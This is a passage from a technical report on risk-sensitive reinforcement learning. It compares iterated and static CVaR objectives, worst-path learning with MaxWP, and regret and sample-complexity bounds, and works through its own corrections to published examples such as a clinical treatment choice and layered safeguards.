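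The same two chain environments provide lower bounds of

H²A·log(1/δ) / (ε²·α·w_min) and A·log(1/δ) / (ε²·α^{H−1}).

In the first case, the upper bound is larger by a factor of HS²/α (own calculation), which is the square of the gap in the regret bounds. So rare states still slow learning even when mistakes during training don't count, because the learner has to wait until it has visited those states often enough.

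### Learning from a simulator

The learner does not have to wait to reach a rare state if it can start in any state. Part of the theory allows this by assuming a generative model, a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a next state drawn from the true transition probabilities.

Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study this case for a family of risk measures that includes CVaR, applied at every step. Their tasks have no fixed end. Instead, a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, and 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the episode length. The algorithm queries every action in every state equally often, estimates the transition probabilities, and plans with the estimates as if they were exact. It needs no exploration bonus. For CVaR, the total number of samples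 that guarantees a policy within ε of the best is, up to logarithms,

SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁶α²).

An earlier analysis that they cite, designed for CVaR alone, gives a fourth power instead of the sixth. Neither bound contains a reach probability or a power of 1/α that grows with the horizon, even though the policy must be near-optimal from every state. Du and colleagues require near-optimality only from the starting state.

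The objective is as risk-averse as before, and the distorted probabilities still concentrate on the worst next states. But when the learner has sampled every state equally often, the estimation error is about the same everywhere. The distorted visitation probabilities at each step sum to 1, so the weighted average of the errors can't exceed the largest error. The errors then add up over the steps instead of growing exponentially (own derivation).

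In the chain example, the learner needed about 8,000 tries of each action in the last state. With a simulator, that takes 8,000 queries per action instead of 8 million episodes. The factor in the regret bound therefore comes from having to run episodes to reach the rare states, although iterated CVaR is the reason the learner needs information about them.

Mortensen and Talebi also claim that the number of samples must grow like 1/α² as α shrinks, whereas the earlier lower bound they cite grows like 1/α. A simple example casts doubt on this claim. Suppose one transition leads to a bad state with probability α and a loss of 1. With N samples, the estimate of that probability is typically off by about √(α/N), and the CVaR by about 1/√(αN), so roughly 1/(αε²) samples are enough to estimate the CVaR to within ε (own calculation). Further steps should add factors of the horizon rather than of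 1/α. The claim deserves checking before anyone relies on it, though the absence of a reach probability does not depend on the 1/α² rate.

In Du and colleagues' unmanned helicopter example, an engineer who can trigger a sensor failure on demand, in software or on a test stand, doesn't have to wait for one to occur in flight. The benefit depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces such failures. If the engineer has to build the simulator from flight records, the records will contain few failures, so the engineer can't be sure the simulated ones are realistic.

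## The limit in which only the worst path counts

As α approaches 0, a policy's value under either objective approaches the lowest return the policy can produce. Du and colleagues call this limit Worst Path RL, and Wang and colleagues note that static CVaR has the same limit.

The two objectives reduce to the worst-path value at different levels of α. In the earlier two-stage case, the danger state has probability 0.1, and the gamble there loses 1 with probability 0.1. The iterated loss is 1 for every α up to 0.1, because the worst outcome of each transition then makes up the entire worst α fraction. The static loss is 1 only for α up to 0.01, the probability of the complete path (own calculation). In general, iterated CVaR equals the worst-path value once α is no larger than the smallest positive transition probability. Static CVaR does so only when α is no larger than the probability of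 the policy's worst return, which can shrink exponentially with episode length.

At the limit, static and iterated CVaR are equal, so they no longer differ in time consistency. The lowest return over all paths is the immediate reward plus the lowest value among the possible next states, so taking the minimum once gives the same number as taking it at every step. In the earlier example of a reversal at α = 0.5, the worst-case criterion favours the sure loss both at the start and in the bad state. The timing of uncertainty also stops mattering. In the earlier machine-fault example, the worst-case loss is 1 whether one random event decides the outcome or two. The worst case is one of the two exceptions that *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* allows.

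Reinforcement learning researchers used this criterion before they used CVaR. In *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Heger (1994) warned that expected values can be an unreliable basis for decisions and proposed minimising the worst-case total discounted cost instead. He gave dynamic programming algorithms for this minimax criterion and a learning algorithm, Q̂-learning, modelled on Q-learning. A follow-up, *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996), analysed how much performance suffers when a learner uses approximate values. Du and colleagues add a bound on the regret.

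### Which transitions are possible

The Bellman equations for the worst path are those for iterated CVaR with a minimum in place of the CVaR:

Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + min of V_{h+1}(s′) over all s′ with p(s′ | s, a) > 0.

In this limit, all that matters about a transition's probability is whether it is positive. Lowering it from one half to one in a billion leaves every value unchanged, but lowering it further to zero can change the best policy.

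A learner therefore needs only a list of the next states that each action can lead to, without estimates of their frequencies. With a complete list, it can compute the best policy exactly. But a next state missing from the list may be impossible or merely rare, so the learner can't be sure the list is complete.

Suppose that, with probability 0.99, an episode ends with a return of 1. Otherwise the learner enters a state with two actions. The safe action gives a return of 0.6, and the risky one gives 1 with probability 0.999 and 0 with probability 0.001. The worst-path value is 0.6 for the policy that takes the safe action and 0 for the policy that takes the risky one. However, the risky action looks better until the learner has seen it fail.

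### MaxWP

The algorithm of Du and colleagues, MaxWP, repeats three steps in every episode:

1. Work backward from the last step, valuing each action at its reward plus the lowest estimated value among the next states it has led to so far.
2. Play the action with the highest estimate in each state.
3. Add any newly observed next states to the list.

(The published pseudocode does not define the estimate for an action the learner has never tried. The argument below requires one at least as high as the true value, such as the highest return still possible.)

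MaxWP needs no exploration bonus because an estimated minimum can only be too high. Suppose an action can lead to states worth 3, 2 and 0.5, and the learner has seen only the first two, so its estimate is 2. Seeing the third state would lower the estimate to 0.5, and no further data could lower it more. But an estimated average can be too low after a few unlucky draws.

Estimates also never rise as data accumulate. So once the learner has the correct values along the optimal policy's paths and ranks every worse action there below the best one, that ranking is permanent. From then on it plays optimally in every episode, although it cannot determine that its policy is optimal.

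In the invented case, MaxWP keeps choosing the risky action as long as every return is 1. The first failure comes after 1,000 visits to the state on average, or 100,000 episodes. The estimate then drops to 0, and the learner takes the safe action from then on. Each episode before the failure adds 0.6 to the regret, even if it never reaches the state, so the total is about 60,000 on average and does not grow afterwards (own calculation).

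### A regret bound without K

The general bound rests on a similar observation. If the learner has already seen every transition on the worst path of the policy it is about to play, its estimate for that policy is at most the policy's true worst return. The estimate is also at least the best achievable value, so the policy must be optimal. An episode can therefore add regret only if the policy's worst path contains a transition the learner has never seen (own derivation, shorter than the published proof).

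Let v(s, a) be the smallest positive probability, over all policies, of visiting state s and taking action a there at least once in an episode. Let p(s, a) be the smallest positive transition probability from that pair. If a missing transition starts at the pair, each episode reveals it with probability at least v(s, a) · p(s, a). Du and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of MaxWP is at most a constant times

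Σ over (s, a) of H / ( v(s, a) · p(s, a) ) · log(SA/δ).

The number of episodes K does not appear. For a pair with v = 0.01 and p = 0.001, as in the invented case, the factor is 1/(0.01 · 0.001) = 100,000, not counting H and the logarithm.

A constant bound can still be very large. With S = 10, A = 4 and δ = 0.05, the explicit constants in the proof allow about 11.5 million episodes of regret from this one pair (own calculation), compared with an average of 100,000 in the example. As in the bound for iterated CVaR, the sum includes every pair and every rare transition, even those that don't lead anywhere bad.

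The matching lower bound applies to every algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than K in all environments. This condition excludes an algorithm that always plays the same action and happens to be right. In one environment, any algorithm that meets the condition has an expected regret of at least the order of

max over (s, a) of H / ( v(s, a) · p(s, a) ),

where the maximum covers pairs whose action is not optimal at some step. The environment is again a chain of rare transitions. In its last state, one of two actions is safe and the other leads to a bad end state with a small probability. Until the learner has seen that happen, it can't tell which action is which. The two factors for rarity are therefore unavoidable in general. What remains between the bounds is the logarithm and the difference between a sum over all pairs and the largest single term.

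The factor H in the lower bound appears in the appendix but not in the main text, and the printed environment doesn't support it. The first state of the chain can also lead straight to the bad end state, which limits the worst return to 0.2(H − 1) whatever the learner does later. A wrong choice at the end of an n-state chain lowers this to 0.2(H − n), a difference of 0.2(n − 1) instead of the claimed 0.6(H − n). With H = 100 and n = 5, the difference is 0.8 instead of 57. Removing the direct transition is enough to restore the claim (own calculation).

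### Why the bounds diverge while the limit is constant

These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones. Regret stops growing with K in the worst-path limit, even though the lower bounds for iterated CVaR, H√(AK/(α·w_min)), and static CVaR, √(SAK/α), both go to infinity as α approaches 0.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) resolves the same puzzle for a learner with a simulator. If α is at most p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in the environment, CVaR equals the minimum, and lowering α further changes nothing. The paper's lower bound for small α relies on hard environments in which some transitions to bad states have probability below α, which this condition rules out.

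The same explanation applies to the regret bounds of Du and colleagues and to static CVaR (this argument and the calculations in the rest of this discussion of the bounds are this report's own). In the chain environment used for the iterated lower bound, an ordinary action in the last state fails with probability α and the better one with probability α − η. Suppose these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.0475, and the risk level is then lowered to 0.04 without changing the environment. Failures now make up all of the worst 4% of outcomes under either action, so the two actions have the same value and choosing the ordinary one causes no regret. To keep the problem hard, a designer would have to lower the failure probabilities along with α.

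The static lower bound works the same way. Its two slot machines fail with probabilities α and α − ε, and both have a CVaR of 0 at any risk level of α − ε or below. Both bounds use a different environment for each α, so neither implies that regret diverges in any single environment.

When every possible transition has a probability of at least α, the learner also has less to find out. It only needs to know whether failure is possible, and observing one failure is enough to show that. When the failure probability is just below α, the value depends on what fraction of the worst α of outcomes are failures, so the learner has to estimate a frequency, and the error of that estimate shrinks only like 1/√n after n tries.

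The upper bound for ICVaR-RM diverges because the algorithm's bonus contains 1/α, which keeps growing as α shrinks, even after the objective has stopped changing. A learner that knows p_min could run the algorithm at level p_min instead of a smaller α. The objective would be the same, and the guarantee would contain 1/p_min in place of 1/α.

The worst path is still a hard objective, because although MaxWP's regret is constant in a fixed environment, that constant grows without limit as p shrinks. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 0 with probability 1/K and 1 otherwise. Over K episodes, the learner has at least about a 37% chance of never seeing the failure, and until it does, it can only guess which action is safe. For at least one choice of which action can fail, its expected regret is about 0.18K or more. If the environment can depend on K, worst-path regret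 therefore grows in proportion to K, faster than the √K growth possible with a fixed positive α. The diverging lower bounds are consistent with this.

### When can the learner stop?

For iterated CVaR, ICVaR-BPI can detect when its policy is good enough to stop. Du and colleagues leave open the corresponding problem for the worst path because they have no way to build confidence intervals around a minimum.

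The obstacle is a transition that the learner has never seen. If the transition has probability p, the learner fails to see it in all n visits with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Keeping this below 5% takes about 3/p visits, since ln 20 is about 3. For the risky action above, that is roughly 3,000 visits, or 300,000 episodes at one visit per 100 episodes (own calculation).

But the learner doesn't know p. After 3,000 tries without a failure, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about one in 1,000, but not that it is zero. The action's worst-path value is 1 if the probability is zero and 0 otherwise. Under iterated CVaR at α = 0.05, a remaining failure probability of one in a million would change the action's value by at most 0.00002 (own calculation), so the learner could safely ignore it.

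A known lower bound on p removes the obstacle. With a simulator, Deng and colleagues show that a number of samples of order

(SA/p_min) · (1 + log(SA/δ))

is enough to find an exactly optimal policy, and that the factor SA/p_min is unavoidable. Neither the required accuracy nor the length of the horizon appears, since the learner either knows the worst next state of every pair or doesn't. For S = 10, A = 4, p_min = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, about 6,700 samples per pair suffice, or 267,000 in total (own calculation).

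A learner without a simulator can use the same idea. It can stop once it has tried every action its current policy may take, in every state that policy is known to reach, often enough to have seen all transitions of probability p_min or more. With high probability, the policy's estimated worst return is then exact, and since MaxWP never underestimates the best value, the policy is optimal (own derivation). Learning is still slow when some states are hard to reach, and the rule can fail if some transitions are less likely than the assumed p_min.

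### Ignoring likelihood

The worst-path criterion ignores how likely the worst path is, which is the obvious objection to it. In the invented case, the risky action has an average return of 0.999 and the safe one 0.6. The safe action is optimal under the criterion, and would still be optimal if the chance of failure were one in a billion instead of one in 1,000. The risky action has the higher iterated CVaR at every α above 0.0025 when the chance of failure is one in 1,000, and at every α above 0.0000000025 when it is one in a billion (own calculation). *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* describes worst-case optimality as "typically too restrictive".

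The criterion also treats two policies as equally good if they share the same worst outcome, even when one crashes in half of all episodes and the other in one out of a billion. If every available policy can end in the same disaster, as when even a parked car can be hit, the criterion gives no reason to prefer the safest. A designer could break such ties by average return, but then the decisions that matter would depend on the average.

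The criterion is easier to defend when the worst outcome is unacceptable and some policy rules it out. Du and colleagues mention clinical treatment planning, where the worst case can be disastrous. If one treatment can cause a fatal reaction and an adequate alternative cannot, a planner may reasonably reject the first treatment even if it offers a faster recovery.

Another defence is that small probabilities are hard to verify. By the calculation above, supporting a claim that the failure probability is at most one in a billion, at 95% confidence, takes about three billion tries without a failure. Where nobody has such data, a criterion that doesn't use the probability avoids relying on a guess.

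The worst-path objective still relies on someone's judgement of what is possible. Almost any physical action has some conceivable path to disaster, so a modeller who wants a useful answer has to leave out the most far-fetched ones, which amounts to choosing a probability cut-off by hand. In MaxWP, the cut-off depends on the amount of data. After n tries of an action, MaxWP will usually not have seen any outcome much rarer than 1/n, and it plans as if that outcome could not happen.

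## Which objective avoids catastrophic trajectories

At any α above 0, both CVaR objectives depend on the probability of a catastrophe, which the worst-path criterion ignores. Du and colleagues claim that iterated CVaR favors actions with a smaller probability of reaching catastrophic states, while static CVaR favors actions that perform better in general but may be more likely to reach one. Wang and colleagues describe the iterated objective as "more conservative".

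Du and colleagues' claim is about which policy an objective chooses. "Conservative" can also refer to a separate matter, the size of the loss that an objective assigns to a given policy. The test of both senses assumes that the planner knows every transition probability, so learning errors cannot affect the results.

### The clinical example

Du and colleagues support their claim with a treatment-planning example at α = 0.05. A doctor chooses between treatments a₁ and a₂, each of which then passes through two random stages. Each stage goes badly with probability 5% under a₁ and 1% under a₂. Under either treatment, two bad stages mean death, at a cost of 1, and no bad stages mean a cure, at a cost of 0. One bad stage leaves the patient much better but not cured under a₁, at a cost of 0.4, and only getting better under a₂, at a cost of 0.5.

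In the preprint, a₁ has a static CVaR of 0.43 and a₂ has one of 0.501, so an agent minimizing static CVaR chooses a₁. Their iterated CVaRs are 1 and 0.2, respectively, so an agent minimizing iterated CVaR chooses a₂, which has the lower chance of death.

The figure of 0.501 is wrong. It treats the worst 5% of patients under a₂ as consisting of deaths (0.01%) and patients with a cost of 0.5 (the other 4.99%). But only 1.98% of patients have a cost of 0.5. The remaining 3.01% of the tail are fully cured, so the correct value is

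(0.0001 · 1 + 0.0198 · 0.5) / 0.05 = 0.2.

Static CVaR therefore also chooses a₂, so the example as published shows no disagreement between the two objectives (own calculation). The static and iterated values of a₂ are equal because each bad stage adds 0.5 to the cost and all patients with a bad stage fall within the worst 5%.

Du and colleagues also use the example to show that iterated CVaR is not the same as static CVaR at level α^H, and this point still holds after the correction. For a₂, static CVaR at level α³ is 0.9, while iterated CVaR is 0.2.

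### A repaired version

A small change restores the disagreement. Suppose that under a₂, the second stage goes badly with probability 5% instead of 1% when the first stage went well. Now 5.95% of patients have some cost, which is enough to fill the tail, and the static value really is 0.501. The results are as follows (own calculation):

| | a₁ | a₂ as published | a₂ repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death (cost 1) | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
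| Getting better (cost 0.5) | 0 | 1.98% | 5.94% |
| Much better (cost 0.4) | 9.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Fully cured (cost 0) | 90.25% | 98.01% | 94.05% |
| Average cost | 0.0405 | 0.01 | 0.0298 |
| Static CVaR | 0.43 | 0.2 | 0.501 |
| Iterated CVaR | 1 | 0.2 | 0.52 |

Static CVaR now selects a₁, although a₁ is 25 times as likely as a₂ to kill the patient. Iterated CVaR selects a₂. Du and colleagues describe this pattern, and it doesn't depend on a finely tuned risk level, since static CVaR selects a₁ at every α between about 0.015 and 0.07 (own calculation).

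The paper's explanation that static CVaR favours the action with "better average therapeutic effects" needs correcting, though. In the repaired version, a₁ has the higher average cost and cures fewer patients. Its only advantage is in the worst 5%, where most patients have a cost of 0.4 instead of 0.5, and this small improvement for many patients outweighs the extra deaths.

How much the deaths count depends on the cost the designer assigned to death, which here is only twice that of "getting better". If it were above about 2.5, five times that of "getting better", static CVaR would choose a₂ as well (own calculation). A designer who finds the choice of a₁ shocking may have set the cost of death too low.

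### Two safeguards that must both fail

The opposite can also happen. Here is an invented case, again at α = 0.05, in which catastrophe has a loss of 1 and everything else a loss of 0. One design has a single safeguard that fails with probability 4%. Another has a main safeguard that fails with probability 5% and a backup that, when needed, also fails with probability 5%. The two-layer design ends in catastrophe with probability 0.25% (own calculation):

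| Design | Chance of catastrophe | Static CVaR | Iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single safeguard | 4% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Main safeguard and backup | 0.25% | 0.05 | 1 |

Iterated CVaR chooses the single safeguard, which is 16 times as likely to end in catastrophe. Static CVaR chooses the two-layer design.

The main safeguard's 5% chance of failure makes up the entire worst-case tail of the first transition, so the recursion treats that failure as certain. It treats the backup's failure the same way. The iterated loss is therefore 1 with or without the backup, and a third layer that failed 5% of the time would not lower it either. In general, adding a safeguard that fails with probability α or more does not lower the iterated loss. This is a serious defect in an objective meant for safety-critical tasks, because engineers often make systems safe by layering imperfect safeguards.

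Assigning a larger loss to catastrophe can fix the static choice in the clinical example, but it doesn't help here. If catastrophe has loss D, the iterated losses are 0.8D and D, so increasing D doesn't change the ranking.

With these particular numbers, the mistake occurs only for α between 4% and 6.25%, but similar cases exist at every α below 1. Compare a single event of probability p with two successive events of probability r each, where r is at most α. The true chance of catastrophe in the second case is r². The iterated loss is p/α for the single event and r²/α² for the pair, so iterated CVaR prefers the single event whenever

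p < r²/α.

It can therefore accept up to 1/α times the risk, or 20 times at α = 0.05 (own derivation). This comes from the dependence on when uncertainty is resolved, as in the machine-fault example.

A milder per-step level reduces the problem. At √0.05, or about 0.224, iterated CVaR gives the correct choice in both examples. It assigns a loss of 0.18 to the single safeguard and 0.05 to the two-layer design, and a cost of 0.19 to a₁ and 0.13 to the repaired a₂. But it would still rank a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time above the two-layer design, which fails 0.25% of the time (own calculation).

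If every failure probability in the model were 20 times too low, the single safeguard would be safer, because it would fail 80% of the time while both safeguards in the two-layer design would be certain to fail. A defender of the iterated objective could again appeal to such errors, but the claim that iterated CVaR prefers actions less likely to reach catastrophe is about the actual probabilities.

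When losses are all-or-nothing, as in this case, static CVaR has a simple form. If P is the chance of catastrophe, then

static loss = min(1, P/α).

The static CVaR loss never decreases as P increases, so static CVaR never ranks a policy above one that is less likely to end in catastrophe, though it may rank them equally. The iterated loss is the chance of catastrophe under the distorted transition probabilities, which can rank policies differently from the true chance (own derivation). So when avoiding the catastrophe is all that matters, Du and colleagues have the comparison backwards. Static CVaR can favor the policy more likely to end in catastrophe only when some outcomes lie between catastrophe and complete success, like the partial recoveries in the clinical example.

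### A constant risk at every step

Many tasks, such as driving, carry a small risk throughout. Suppose each of H steps ends in catastrophe with probability q < α, and the episode otherwise continues. Catastrophe has a loss of 1, and reaching the end has a loss of 0.

For iterated CVaR, the worst share of each transition contains all of the catastrophes, which make up a fraction q/α of it. The rest of the share consists of continuing. If L_h is the loss from step h, then

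L_h = q/α + (1 − q/α) · L_{h+1}, with L_{H+1} = 0.

Working backward gives the iterated loss for the whole episode. The chance of catastrophe over H steps is 1 − (1 − q)^H, which gives the static loss:

iterated loss = 1 − (1 − q/α)^H,

static loss = min( 1, (1 − (1 − q)^H)/α ).

With a per-step catastrophe probability of q = 0.001, a horizon of H = 100 steps and a CVaR level of α = 0.05, the true chance of catastrophe is 9.5%. The loss is 0.867 under iterated CVaR and 1 under static CVaR (own calculation), so iterated CVaR, supposedly the more conservative objective, assigns the lower loss here.

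This holds for every q below α and every H. To prove it, split each quantity by the step at which the catastrophe happens:

iterated loss = Σ over h = 1, …, H of (q/α) · (1 − q/α)^{h−1},

chance of catastrophe, divided by α = Σ over h = 1, …, H of (q/α) · (1 − q)^{h−1}.

Since q/α is at least q, each term in the first sum is at most the matching term in the second. The iterated loss also can't exceed 1. It is therefore never greater than the static loss (own derivation).

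The result follows from how the two adversaries in the earlier comparison change probabilities. When the iterated adversary makes a catastrophe more likely at an early step, fewer episodes survive to the later steps, so the probability of later catastrophes rises by less. The static adversary can multiply the probability of every trajectory that ends in catastrophe by 1/α, whichever step the catastrophe happens at, as long as the original probabilities of these trajectories sum to at most α.

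#### When the objectives stop noticing the risk

In this example, the static loss reaches 1 at 52 steps, where the chance of catastrophe first exceeds 5%. The iterated loss at that point is 0.65. Beyond 52 steps, the worst 5% of episodes are all catastrophes, so static CVaR at α = 0.05 is indifferent between a 6% chance of catastrophe and certain catastrophe. If the safer policy incurs any extra loss, static CVaR prefers the more dangerous one, however large the loss assigned to catastrophe.

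Iterated CVaR keeps distinguishing policies as long as the risk per step is below α, but the differences can become tiny. One way to measure this is to ask how much a planner would pay, as a certain cost at the start, to halve the risk per step from 0.002 to 0.001. The table shows the highest acceptable price, on a scale where catastrophe costs 1 (own calculation, α = 0.05):

| Steps | Chance of catastrophe before and after | Price under average loss | Price under static CVaR | Price under iterated CVaR |
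|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% and 1.0% | 0.010 | 0.197 | 0.152 |
| 100 | 18.1% and 9.5% | 0.086 | 0 | 0.116 |
| 1,000 | 86.5% and 63.2% | 0.233 | 0 | 0.000000002 |

Over 10 steps, preventing catastrophe is worth far more under either CVaR objective than under the ordinary average. Over 100 steps, it is worth nothing under static CVaR, but still worth more under iterated CVaR than under the average. Over 1,000 steps, almost a quarter of episodes would end in catastrophe, and preventing this has noticeable value only under the average.

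The iterated loss in this task is roughly 1 − e^{−qH/α}, so it barely changes with risk once qH, the total risk over the episode, is many times α. The static CVaR loss stops changing once the chance of catastrophe exceeds α. If even the best policy is fairly dangerous, reducing the danger may therefore barely lower either loss when α is small, even though a small α is usually meant to express more caution.

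### What "more conservative" can mean

Petrik and Ghavamzadeh give another example in which iterated CVaR assigns the smaller loss. A driver can buy plain insurance for $9, or take a safety exam and get a custom contract. The driver passes the exam with probability 1/2. If the driver passes, the custom contract pays $5 with probability 2/3 and costs $20 with probability 1/3. If the driver fails, it costs $5 with probability 2/3 and $10 with probability 1/3. The risk level is α = 2/3.

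The custom contract has six equally likely outcomes, and static CVaR averages the worst four: (20 + 10 + 5 + 5)/4, a cost of $10. Static CVaR therefore favours the plain insurance. After either exam result, the CVaR of what remains is a cost of $7.50, so the iterated value at the start is also $7.50. Iterated CVaR favours the custom contract, with its one-in-six chance of losing $20. (The slides conclude that the driver should consistently prefer the plain insurance, which contradicts their own figures.)

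*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* gives the exact conditions under which one objective always assigns at least as high a loss as the other. Its CVaR results, which summarise a 2012 companion paper by Huang and colleagues, cover two random stages with N equally likely branches at each point. The iterated objective can use different levels at the two stages, α₁ and then α₂, while the static objective uses a single level α.

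- The iterated loss never exceeds the static loss exactly when α₁ · α₂ ≥ α.
- The static loss never exceeds the iterated loss exactly when α₁ ≤ max(1/N, α) and α₂ ≤ max(1/N, Nα − N + 1).

The condition α₁ · α₂ ≥ α also guarantees the result for any other tree of outcomes. It agrees with the earlier bound between iterated CVaR at α and static CVaR at αⁿ.

For example, suppose N = 100 and the level is 0.05 everywhere. The iterated loss is sometimes higher, because 0.05 · 0.05 = 0.0025 is below 0.05. The iterated loss is guaranteed to be at least as high as the static one only if α₂ is at most 0.01, which means the planner considers only the worst of the 100 branches at the second stage (own calculation). A level of 0.05 is too high for this, so the static loss is sometimes higher too. With 20 or fewer branches, 0.05 is low enough, because each branch has a probability of at least 5%.

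The paper shows that applying CVaR at the first stage and the worst case at the second always gives a loss at least as high as the static one, but that the reverse order may not. In the driving example, taking the worst case over the exam result still gives a cost of $7.50, since both results have that value, and this is below the static $10. Taking the worst case within each contract gives costs of $20 and $10, and the CVaR over the exam result is then $17.50 (own calculation).

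#### How far apart the values can be

According to the same paper, when losses are never negative and α is the same at all n random stages, the iterated loss can be up to 1/α^{n−1} times the static loss. The two-layer design reaches this limit for two stages at α = 0.05, with an iterated loss of 1 and a static loss of 0.05.

The static loss can also exceed the iterated one, but by much less. For two stages with the same α, the paper's general formula gives a maximum ratio of 2 − α, so the static loss is always less than twice the iterated one (own derivation). One example comes close to this maximum at α = 0.05. It has a 5% chance of leading to a state with a certain loss of 1, and otherwise leads to a state with a one-in-1,000 chance of a loss of 50. Both states have a CVaR of 1, so the iterated loss is 1. The static tail contains all the losses of 50 and nearly all the losses of 1, and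 its average is 1.93 (own calculation).

For two stages at α = 0.05, iterated CVaR can assign a loss 20 times as high as static CVaR does, but never less than about half as high. It is therefore roughly accurate to call iterated CVaR's values more conservative.

However, an objective that assigns higher losses does not necessarily lead to safer choices. Doubling every loss, for example, would not change any decision. Iterated CVaR changes decisions because it increases some losses more than others, and a planner that greatly overestimates the danger of the safer option will choose the more dangerous one.

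Even a version of iterated CVaR that is guaranteed to be at least as pessimistic as static CVaR can prefer the more dangerous design. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* identifies the version that assigns the lowest losses while meeting this guarantee. It uses level α at the start, then takes the worst case in every state reached with probability at most 1 − α, which is 95% at α = 0.05. This measure assigns a loss of 0.8 to the single safeguard, which has a 4% risk, and 1 to the two-layer design, which has a 0.25% risk, so it prefers the single safeguard (own calculation).

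### Limiting the chance of catastrophe directly

A designer who wants catastrophe to be rare can instead limit its probability to at most δ and pick the best policy within that limit. A limit of 0.1% excludes a₁ in the repaired clinical example and allows a₂. A limit of 1% excludes the single safeguard and allows the two-layer design. The limit favors the safer option in both cases because it depends only on the catastrophe's probability, not on the other outcomes in the tail or the number of stages.

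Planning with a limit on the chance of catastrophe is comparatively easy when the model is known. That chance is the average of a quantity that equals 1 if catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise, so ordinary planning for averages applies. The planner adds a penalty for catastrophe to the usual objective and raises the penalty until the best policy satisfies the limit. Meeting the limit exactly may require choosing at random between two policies at the start of an episode. The state has to record whether a catastrophe has occurred, but the planner doesn't need to track a remaining budget or distort probabilities.

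Du and colleagues cite several related approaches. Some minimise expected total cost under a CVaR-based constraint. Others keep the agent within a set of safe states or steer it away from dead ends, which are states from which a bad ending is certain within a finite number of steps.

A constraint on CVaR also limits the chance of catastrophe indirectly. Suppose catastrophe has a loss of 1, every other loss lies between 0 and 1, and a policy has a CVaR loss of v, where v is less than 1. The chance of catastrophe P then satisfies (own derivation)

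P ≤ αv if v is the static loss,

P ≤ 1 − (1 − v)^α if v is the iterated loss.

The static bound follows from the formula for all-or-nothing losses, since partial losses can only increase v. The iterated bound holds for any number of steps, and its proof works backward from the end of the episode. Counting every loss except catastrophe as 0 can only lower v, so the proof uses this simpler case. Let x be the chance of avoiding catastrophe under the distorted probabilities. The claim is that the true chance of avoiding it is at least x^α. This is clear at the end of the episode, where both chances are 0 or 1.

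For an earlier step, suppose the claim holds for all next states. Let t be the distorted chance of avoiding catastrophe in the state at the cut-off. The next states in the worst share α have distorted chances between 0 and t, with an average of x, and the rest have at least t. Because a power between 0 and 1 is a concave function, the average of the α-th powers over the worst share is at least (x/t) · t^α. The true chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore at least

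t^α · ( α · x/t + 1 − α ) ≥ x^α,

where the last step is the inequality between weighted arithmetic and geometric means. (If t is 0, then x is 0 too and there is nothing to prove.)

In the constant-risk example, the iterated loss of 0.867 implies that the chance of catastrophe is at most 9.6%. The true chance is 9.5%, so the bound can be quite tight. At α = 0.05, a static loss of at most 0.02 or an iterated loss of at most about 0.0198 guarantees that the chance is no more than 0.1% (own calculation).

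This supports a weaker form of Du and colleagues' claim. A policy with a low iterated loss is unlikely to end in catastrophe, however long the episode. But a planner who requires a low iterated loss may reject policies that are safe enough, such as the two-layer design.

An explicit limit requires the designer to decide what counts as a catastrophe and how likely it may be, whereas CVaR can work with a continuous scale of losses. The limit also provides no incentive to reduce the risk further once a policy satisfies it. In some tasks, policies may be unable to satisfy the limit at all. If every policy in the 100-step task has a risk of at least 0.001 per step, none can meet a limit of 5%, and the designer needs a fallback rule, such as minimising the chance of catastrophe.

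A limit on the probability of catastrophe that applies only from the start of an episode can also let the agent gamble midway through, as static CVaR can. Suppose the agent enters a danger state in one episode out of 100, and catastrophe can happen only there. An overall limit of 0.1% then allows a 10% chance of catastrophe once the agent is in the danger state. The designer can apply the limit from every state instead, but an agent already in a dangerous state may have no action that satisfies it.

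## How much harm a low-regret learner may do while learning

The comparison of treatments and safeguards left out learning. When a learner trains in the real world, its mistakes affect real patients and aircraft, and it can cause many accidents before it reaches a very safe policy.

### A safe final policy and safe learning

In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) look for a policy with high static CVaR using as little experience as possible. They distinguish this goal from safe exploration, which means avoiding very poor outcomes during learning. They recommend their method where some outcomes are "undesirable but not catastrophic". Their tests include simulated diabetes and HIV treatment, where a bad training episode harms nobody.

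*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee about the final policy. After on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ measures how much room the safety constraint leaves, its algorithm returns a policy that is within ε of the best and never violates the constraint. The guarantee does not cover the episodes used to find that policy. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats limiting violations during training as a separate goal that can conflict with the others, because cautious exploration may miss a faster or even safer route.

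Wang and colleagues claim that low CVaR regret "guarantees safe exploration" and that finding a good final policy is an easier task. They are right that low regret is the stronger property. If a learner plays K policies, one picked from them at random has an expected gap to the best policy equal to the regret divided by K, so low regret also yields a good policy in expectation. But a method that only has to return a good policy may play terrible ones first.

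Whether low regret makes exploration safe depends on how safe exploration is defined. *SHAPO* (2026) defines its main aim as a low cumulative cost over all the policies run in training. It also tries to limit rare episodes with very high cost. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, require every policy the learner runs to satisfy the safety constraint.

### What a bound on static regret limits

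Take SA = 100 and α = 0.05, with returns between 0 and 1. The leading term of the sharper bound for CVaR-UCBVI is √(SAK/α), so the average gap per episode falls to 0.1 after about

K = SA/(α · 0.1²) = 200,000

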